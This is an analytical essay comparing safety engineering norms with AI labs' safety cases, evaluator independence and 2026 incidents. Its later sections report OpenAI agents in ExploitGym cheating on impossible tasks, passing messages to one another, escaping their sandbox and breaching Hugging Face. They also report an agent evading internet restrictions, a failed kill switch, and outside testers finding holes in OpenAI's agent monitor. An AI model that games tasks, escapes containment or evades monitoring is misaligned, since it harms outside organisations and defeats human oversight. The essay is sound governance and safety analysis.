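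Clymer and colleagues suggested a different precaution, in which reviewers would read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues answer that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that using both would be a bad idea. The employee with the ambiguous test would probably be more careful if she knew that a colleague was being paid to argue the other side. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that reviewers attach written doubts to individual steps in the safety case, which would have a similar effect without a second document.

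Dillon Bowen and colleagues raised another objection, arguing that an evaluation only has to confirm one convincing safety case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading, since military engineers continue to reassess equipment until they retire it. The misreading is understandable, though, for someone who has only seen safety cases about deployment.

Greenblatt also doubts that AI companies will be able to make a highly convincing safety case. According to Mylius, he thinks it would be too hard to secure the models well enough and to rule out that they are scheming (secretly working against their developers). Mylius answers that searching for hazards is still worthwhile when it can't support a strong conclusion, because it gives decision-makers a better idea of the risk. This is a reasonable defence of hazard analysis, but a weaker one of safety cases. If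 nobody can honestly complete the argument that a model is safe, the correct result is a document explaining why the model isn't known to be safe, which would be much like the risk report Greenblatt wants.

### A trial with an invented robot company

AI creates a further problem for safety cases, because a model can now write one. Mylius sees this mainly as an advantage, since a structured analysis breaks down into small tasks that a model could do cheaply. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a case written by a model may read as well as one written by a person, even when no human understands the system. In the past, a good safety case showed that somebody had understood the system well enough to write it.

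They propose that the person who decides on deployment should also have to show that they understand the case. Part of this is a personal statement, backed by tests of whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, predict the effects of a change, and challenge it. The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues worked through a safety case for an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and the researchers studied the danger that the agent might be scheming. They played the roles of the people involved and began with a safety argument that Google DeepMind had published. As they looked for weaknesses, they kept having to revise the decision, the system and the argument. For example, they questioned whether the company could withdraw the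 agent in time after detecting a problem, since some of the agent's code might already be running in robots the company had sold.

This result is useful because switching off an AI model is often presented as the final safeguard. Here, it would stop the agent from writing more code but would not remove the code already in a customer's factory. Someone assessing only the model could easily miss this, but an engineer at the robot company has good reason to consider it.

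The evidence for the method is limited. Barrett and colleagues included the person who had devised its foundations, judged its success themselves, and didn't give the proposed tests to a real decision-maker. They also found that frontier developers don't currently provide a safety case for the general model, an obstacle that no robot company could remove by itself. Customers would benefit from one because they could build it into the safety case for their own product.

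### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said that the complexity added by each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

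The proposal would apply earlier than OpenAI's existing rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability, but requires them during development only for a model that reaches "Critical". The company had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The September proposal would make that kind of decision a routine requirement.

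The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists recommended safeguards, including checks on training data, penalties for models that exploit flaws in their tests, and repeated attempts to break out of the sandboxes that contain the models. Developers should also store unalterable records of what agents do, monitor agents as they work, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested.

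Several senior managers, including a head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

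Some of these rules would help with a danger Mylius had described a year earlier, that a team might delay a shutdown because the research is urgent. A head of safety with a veto has the authority to insist on the shutdown. The automatic pause protects against an alert that nobody sees, but it helps less here because a manager under pressure could acknowledge the alert and let the run continue. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens after the acknowledgement, how long the run may continue, and who else has to agree.

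The proposal largely addresses the York critics' complaint about timing, because it requires an argument while the developer can still change the model. The Indian Express reported that the guidelines initially covered only reinforcement learning, and not the use of models inside the company or by the public. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and stated that the company had introduced safety cases.

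Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for writing separate safety cases for different stages of a model's life, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Suppose the training team accepts a weakness in a model because the sandbox has no internet access. If the deployment team later gives the model a browser, it needs to know that the earlier approval depended on the sandbox. A single case covering the model's whole life would keep that assumption attached to the claim that the weakness is acceptable. Separate reviews at each stage could do so too, but only if the second team reads the first team's reasoning as well as its verdict.

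The critics' point about evidence and argument applies more strongly. The guidelines, as news reports describe them, are mostly a list of good controls. A laboratory could adopt them all without explaining why together they are enough for a particular model. For instance, unalterable records help investigators learn what an agent did, but they don't stop the agent from doing it. In a safety case, the laboratory would have to state which claim the records support and which other safeguard prevents the harm. OpenAI may well do this in its internal cases, but outsiders can't judge those arguments from a description of the process that produced them.

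The proposal covers part of what a hazard log would. Under it, developers should keep records of agents' actions and be able to trace where they have used the output of a misaligned model, for example to train or grade another one, as IT之家 reports. This tracing would be valuable after an incident, much as an airline traces every engine that contains a suspect part. A hazard log would also track dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

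OpenAI's reviewers are still its own managers, although the company has agreed to let four outside organisations assess some of its work, "complementing our safety cases", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Making the managers of a training run responsible for its safety case should make them take the case seriously. It also makes the people who most want the run to go ahead responsible for arguing that it should, so the other reviewers' vetoes matter a great deal.

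OpenAI says that the new requirements slow its releases, and it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the company's own account, and it introduced several measures at once, so the effect of the safety cases alone is unknown. It also says that it strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in. That accident seems to have done more to bring safety cases into the laboratory than any of the trials on paper.

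On 30 November, OpenAI suggested that other companies accept similar limits. Before building more powerful systems, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient, starting with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company argued that a further pause in September had been costly, and that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind. OpenAI proposed setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

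Companies can compare perplexity across models, and it probably gives some warning that a new model will be more capable. But engineers set an integrity level based on what happens if a particular safety function fails. Two copies of the same model have the same perplexity even if one runs in a sandbox and the other can send a company's email. Developers could use a common perplexity threshold to decide when to look harder for hazards, but they would still need to analyze each system separately to find them.

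## Who checks the AI laboratories, measured by engineering norms

OpenAI's own managers review its safety cases for training. On the independence scale in IEC 61508, they count as an independent department at best, and the standard requires an independent organisation for the most dangerous functions. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside organisations work inside their offices. These outsiders meet the standard's rule about who does the checking, but the companies still control much of what the outsiders can see and publish, and no outsider can stop a release.

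### Safety staff inside the companies

Outsiders don't know how many people at the laboratories work on safety. When the companies declined to tell a Bloomberg columnist in 2026, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the column, which appeared in Mint, it identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

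The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and bug bounty participants, but it could easily have missed anyone whose public profile didn't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but offered no figures, and xAI didn't reply. Such counts also depend heavily on how safety work is defined. A documentary cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* puts the number of people focused specifically on AI safety at under 200, about half of what Glass.ai found at just four companies.

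Anthropic objected to the figure of 119 for its own staff, saying that all its key teams work on safety, which is "not siloed into one function". This is a fair objection to the count, but it raises a problem under the rule of independence, because an engineer who trains a model and also looks for its dangers will probably have the same blind spots in both jobs. DO-178C requires somebody other than the author to check certain items, but sets no ratio of checkers to builders. A count of safety staff doesn't show whether a company follows that rule, or whether any of those staff can delay a release.

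### Outside testers before a release

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms. The company offers to pay every tester, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Testers use their own methods but need OpenAI's approval for anything they publish, and the contracts treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential.

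Suppose an outside tester finds that an unreleased OpenAI model will explain how to sabotage a water plant. The tester can tell OpenAI, but can't publish the finding unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

Outside review did sometimes change OpenAI's work. Before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, the company estimated how dangerous they could become if retrained for harm. Outside reviewers recommended changes to the method. OpenAI adopted some, published a list and explained why it rejected the others. This is close to the exchange of written doubts and answers that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

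Taxpayers fund the government institutes, which have no commercial tie to the developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that publishes an AI Safety Index, OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private testers. It gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates, and reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". But the institutes relied on OpenAI for access, and neither has an aviation regulator's power to refuse approval.

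Testing a finished model also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on company procedures that a tester can't learn about from the model alone, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, points out that no test of a final version could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by reviewing a project at several stages, starting with its plans.

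### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work.

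Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so METR's terms seem to have improved late in the negotiations.

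METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR can afford to refuse payment because donors committed about $71 million over six months in 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it still depends on the laboratories' goodwill, because a laboratory that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back.

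UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, and the regulator can punish a bank that ignores the findings.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on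 it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may not count as financially dependent, but it has an obvious reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or controls, or those of their successors. OpenAI selects the employees the team may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial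 reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

Conversations with staff are restricted further. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alarm in August. thezvi reports that Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, which would discourage most people from starting one.

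Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit, were due to begin six weeks of work in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve these staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers. It will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is probably the most useful reader because it doesn't answer to the managers who want to release the model.

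METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but its work will be limited to one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety. This makes Goodfire more like a contractor than an assessor. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a news report cited by thezvi.

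| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | The company | The company | The company |
| Testers under OpenAI's 2025 terms | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | The tester, within the access OpenAI gives | OpenAI approves everything |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, within its access | METR, after narrow redactions |
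| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Transluce, among evaluations that OpenAI selects | Transluce, after redactions, and only about released models |

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge of "employee-like access", and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says staff help assessors find their blind spots, so restricting conversations with staff weakens the assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and kept the final say on much of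 what they investigate. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' announcements support most of the article's factual claims.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is reasonable when early publication could help an attacker. The new terms are better than those of 2025 because assessors can now tell the public when restrictions have affected their conclusions.

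Even short outside reviews can find problems that insiders have missed. In 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had done in a similar exercise at Anthropic. Two people working for three weeks is a small effort by a frontier laboratory's standards, so it is hard to argue that independent checking is too slow for this industry.

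### METR's findings and a model that rates its maker's work

METR has already disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates AI research, and didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It considered a survey on model use weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

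METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic can proceed regardless of METR's review, whereas an assessor under IEC 61508 can recommend rejection.

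The public also can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

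Confidentiality is normal in engineering too, where manufacturers show regulators designs they would never publish. But a regulator can act on secret evidence by refusing to certify an aircraft. METR can influence a company mainly through publicity, so redactions reduce its influence much more.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The company noted that it had used its own models to make these ratings, so it was using one of its products to judge how much work another had done.

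IEC 61508 requires a check by at least another person. A second Claude model isn't another person, and it may not be independent in any useful sense. Two models from one company share much more than Knight and Leveson's student programmers did. Suppose human experts would credit Claude with leading 150 of 1,000 pieces of work. If a model correctly labels all 150 but also credits Claude with leading 13 percent of the rest, the measured share would be about 26 percent instead of 15. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the model would keep making the same error.

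Such a bias could run either way, since a high figure might impress investors and a low one might reassure regulators. Engineers would treat the rating model as a checking tool and qualify it before use. Outsiders could rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and the company could then publish how often their ratings differed from the model's.

Outside reviewers face the same temptation. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material to analyse that it relied heavily on AI agents. The team acknowledged in its report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analysis often lacked key details or was wrong. More time and staff would have reduced the need for the agents.

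### Margins in the companies' frameworks

Aircraft wings have a safety factor of 1.5, but frontier models have no equivalent number. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, looks for something similar in the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the paper in 2025 as the authors' own views. It assesses whether each framework manages the threats the company understands, helps the company understand more, and allows for unforeseen threats. It gives no scores and concentrates on Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks it describes as stronger.

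None of the five frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or how it would estimate that risk. The reviewers also found that the companies wrote as though their tests could not miss anything. For example, Google DeepMind described its measures for models that "pose risks of severe harm". The reviewers inserted "we assess to" before "pose", because a dangerous model that passed the tests by mistake would not receive those measures. By contrast, oil companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to find risks that nobody had documented.

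The review judges documents, so it can't show how the companies behave. The OpenAI framework it used dated from December 2023. The reviewers also believe that building superintelligence now would most likely end in disaster, so probably no framework for building it would satisfy them. A laboratory could object that engineers don't calculate the probability of software design errors either, but a company doesn't need to measure a risk to state how much of it would be too much. NASA publishes such limits for its launches, and an outsider can compare them with whatever evidence exists.

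OpenAI has one practice that works like a safety margin. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had not established that the model reached that level, according to the model's system card. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the company adds safeguards unless it can rule the danger out.

The size of this margin depends on how hard the company looks for the danger. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it tests capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound". This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't really give an upper bound. As Collman and colleagues point out, a test shows only that a model can do at least this much, since a later user may get more out of it by training it further. OpenAI tests refusals of harmful requests at the model's lowest reasoning settings,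 because those account for most use. Aircraft engineers consider every phase of flight, and would likewise want results at every setting.

The precautionary rule counts a threshold as crossed unless the company can rule that out. It would also have changed the outcome of METR's review, because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model needed a higher level of safeguards than the company could provide. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had already deleted an earlier commitment to plan its finances for such a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new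 policy relies more on disclosure through published risk reports, including those that METR reviewed.

A limit that depends on a competitor's progress isn't a design margin, because the load on a wing stays the same when another manufacturer is about to overtake. The argument about careless rivals gives Anthropic's condition some support, but under that condition the promise to pause lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

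### The accord, state bills and peer review

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessors as supporting that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. A company can apparently honour the accord while deciding how much its auditors see.

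Anthropic has backed state transparency bills, including SB 315 in Illinois, but Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough, The Decoder reports. He wants mandatory tests, run by qualified outsiders, for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, a government agency like the FAA could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

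This would require somebody to act on a bad report, whereas nobody has to act on one from the embedded evaluators. It would also make a public body decide what risk is unacceptable, as Khlaaf and West think a democracy should. But FAA staff compare an aircraft with detailed requirements that took decades to develop, and an AI agency would start with hardly any. California has meanwhile sued OpenAI over its incidents, though a lawsuit can't prevent the harm that prompted it.

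Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, proposes that companies also check each other. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he describes how the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged the whole American nuclear industry. Public support fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. Because an accident at one plant could ruin them all, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at every plant. AI companies could similarly evaluate each other's models before release, with independent auditors checking that they followed the rules. Bhardwaj admits that this could turn into a cartel or a publicity exercise, and thinks it would work only with public authority behind it.

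Machine learning researchers already rerun their rivals' programs, so peer review would suit their habits better than most engineering practices do. Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than habit. Nuclear operators can share safety lessons without losing much business, because their plants mostly don't compete for the same customers. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence specifically to keep it from other developers, so it would be very unlikely to invite those developers in to read it.

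## Accidents and insiders' accounts from both professions

Accident investigators and former employees can describe what people actually did when something went wrong, not just what they should have done under standards and company policies. They have described failures in both professions, some of them at companies that had all the expected paperwork.

### The missing interlock on the Therac-25

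The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents, largely from regulators' files and lawsuits, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. The main hazard was that the strong beam would fire when the target wasn't in place. On an older model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, parts of which came from its older machines.

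After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago investigated why his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The students were typing commands in unusual ways, which triggered the same software fault that had killed patients in Texas. The older machine's independent circuits had cut off the beam each time, so the fault had only blown fuses. The old software had seemed safe through years of use because the hardware had prevented this fault from harming patients.

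AECL carried out a hazard analysis in 1983. Its engineers assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and left any remaining errors out of the analysis. They put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no apparent basis. A company manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would only support a claim that the software fails at most about once every 900 hours.

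The Therac-25 had no independent safeguard, and apparently no one independently checked its software, which one person had written. The hazard analysis was inadequate because the engineers had excluded the software, which they had just made responsible for safety.

AECL's first response was also poor. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected a small switch, modified it, and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The following spring, a software fault unrelated to the switch gave two patients at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, fatal overdoses. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to trigger it. A different software fault caused the last overdose, in January 1987. AECL's final corrections, made under pressure from regulators, included the independent hardware protection that the machine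 had lacked.

### The 737 MAX and the checks on paper

Boeing designed the 737 MAX under much stricter rules. Two of the new airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS, meant to improve the aircraft's handling, then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

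Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. For ordinary flight, they rated this "major", two grades below catastrophic, because they assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the failed sensor. On the accident flights, that failure set off several other warnings at once, and the pilots had to make sense of them all.

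The low rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The FAA's rules don't allow any single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a higher rating would have forced Boeing to change the design. Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA staff didn't know about the change. Every later check tested the software against requirements based on the wrong rating.

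Safety checks were also less independent than they looked. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf, while the manufacturer, which wants the approval, continues to pay them. In 2020 the majority staff of the House transport committee published a report on the MAX, based largely on Boeing's internal documents. One of the Boeing engineers in this role had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In an internal survey a year later, 39 percent of the employees in this role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee's majority had political reasons to be hard on Boeing and the FAA, but the engineer's question and the survey came from Boeing itself.

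After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. During that time, aviation was relying on fixing the design after release. The second crash came more than four months after the first, before the software was ready. Regulators then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors.

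### Uber, Cruise and the people around the software

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the program discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's designers hadn't provided for pedestrians outside crosswalks. A hazard analysis for a city street would almost certainly have included them.

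Uber's guard against such mistakes was a human operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but attributed the conditions that allowed it to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with speed or cost. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan. It had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked whether they were watching the road. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. Each of these decisions made testing simpler or cheaper, but together they left a single operator as the last protection.

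Uber stopped testing for about nine months. It put a second operator back in the car and set up a proper safety management system. The NTSB credited these changes, so a company with machine learning habits can evidently adopt safety engineering habits fairly quickly after a death.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over is usually sensible.

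The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met state regulators the next day. At the meeting, staff played a video over a faulty internet connection and didn't mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but didn't conclude that employees had set out to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

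Waymo was running similar taxis in the same city, and still is, with a good injury record. A company can therefore offer a machine learning product without behaving as Uber and Cruise did.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments in 2026, and some broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

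OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure the abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release. It ran the models in a sandbox with some of the normal safeguards off, so that the results would show what the models could really do. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents given those exercises looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave messages for one another, and got access to the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

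In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI listed a series of earlier signs:

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued with the message board in place |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
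| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff shut the service down, cancelled credentials and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | No new alert | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | Another alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

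According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue deserves the most attention. A monitoring tool had worked, and people had investigated and found roughly what was happening. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate that the agents had a message board or why it mattered, although other people in the company had seen it. Mylius had warned of delayed shutdowns a year earlier. On 27 June, someone needed a rule for when a run had to stop and the authority to apply it, because better detection alone would not have helped.

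The repairs on 5 and 6 July resemble AECL's work on the switch. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the evaluations, but within two days agents had found another way out. Closing particular gaps did not remove the hazard, which was that a capable model with a strong reason to cheat could reach outside systems. An engineer would have wanted an independent barrier that didn't depend on finding every gap.

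OpenAI also had a better safeguard than the one it was using. It later ran its customer-facing review system on records from the attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Uber had likewise disabled the car's own automatic braking during tests. Both companies had a reason, since a safeguard that blocks a system's actions also keeps testers from seeing what the system can do. But a test without the normal safeguards is more dangerous than ordinary use, so it needs stronger containment.

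The breach also shows that faulty benchmarks can create a safety risk. An impossible task usually just lowers a model's score, but here it gave the agents a reason to cheat. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 percent. Checking the tasks before use would therefore have been a safety measure as well as a way to get more accurate scores.

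OpenAI shut down all work with the prototype's family of models by 23 July, apart from one overlooked version that it found on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped training and running the prototype and the models derived from it. In August it announced the wider two-week training pause. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems, increased monitoring of agents' actions and reasoning, and began to centralise its incident response. Much as safety engineers have for decades, OpenAI now recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, because no single control should count as fully reliable.

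Anthropic paused too, saying in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that the laboratories never slow down, but they followed incidents, and the first changes didn't prevent another one. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI paused again. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* also mentions a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

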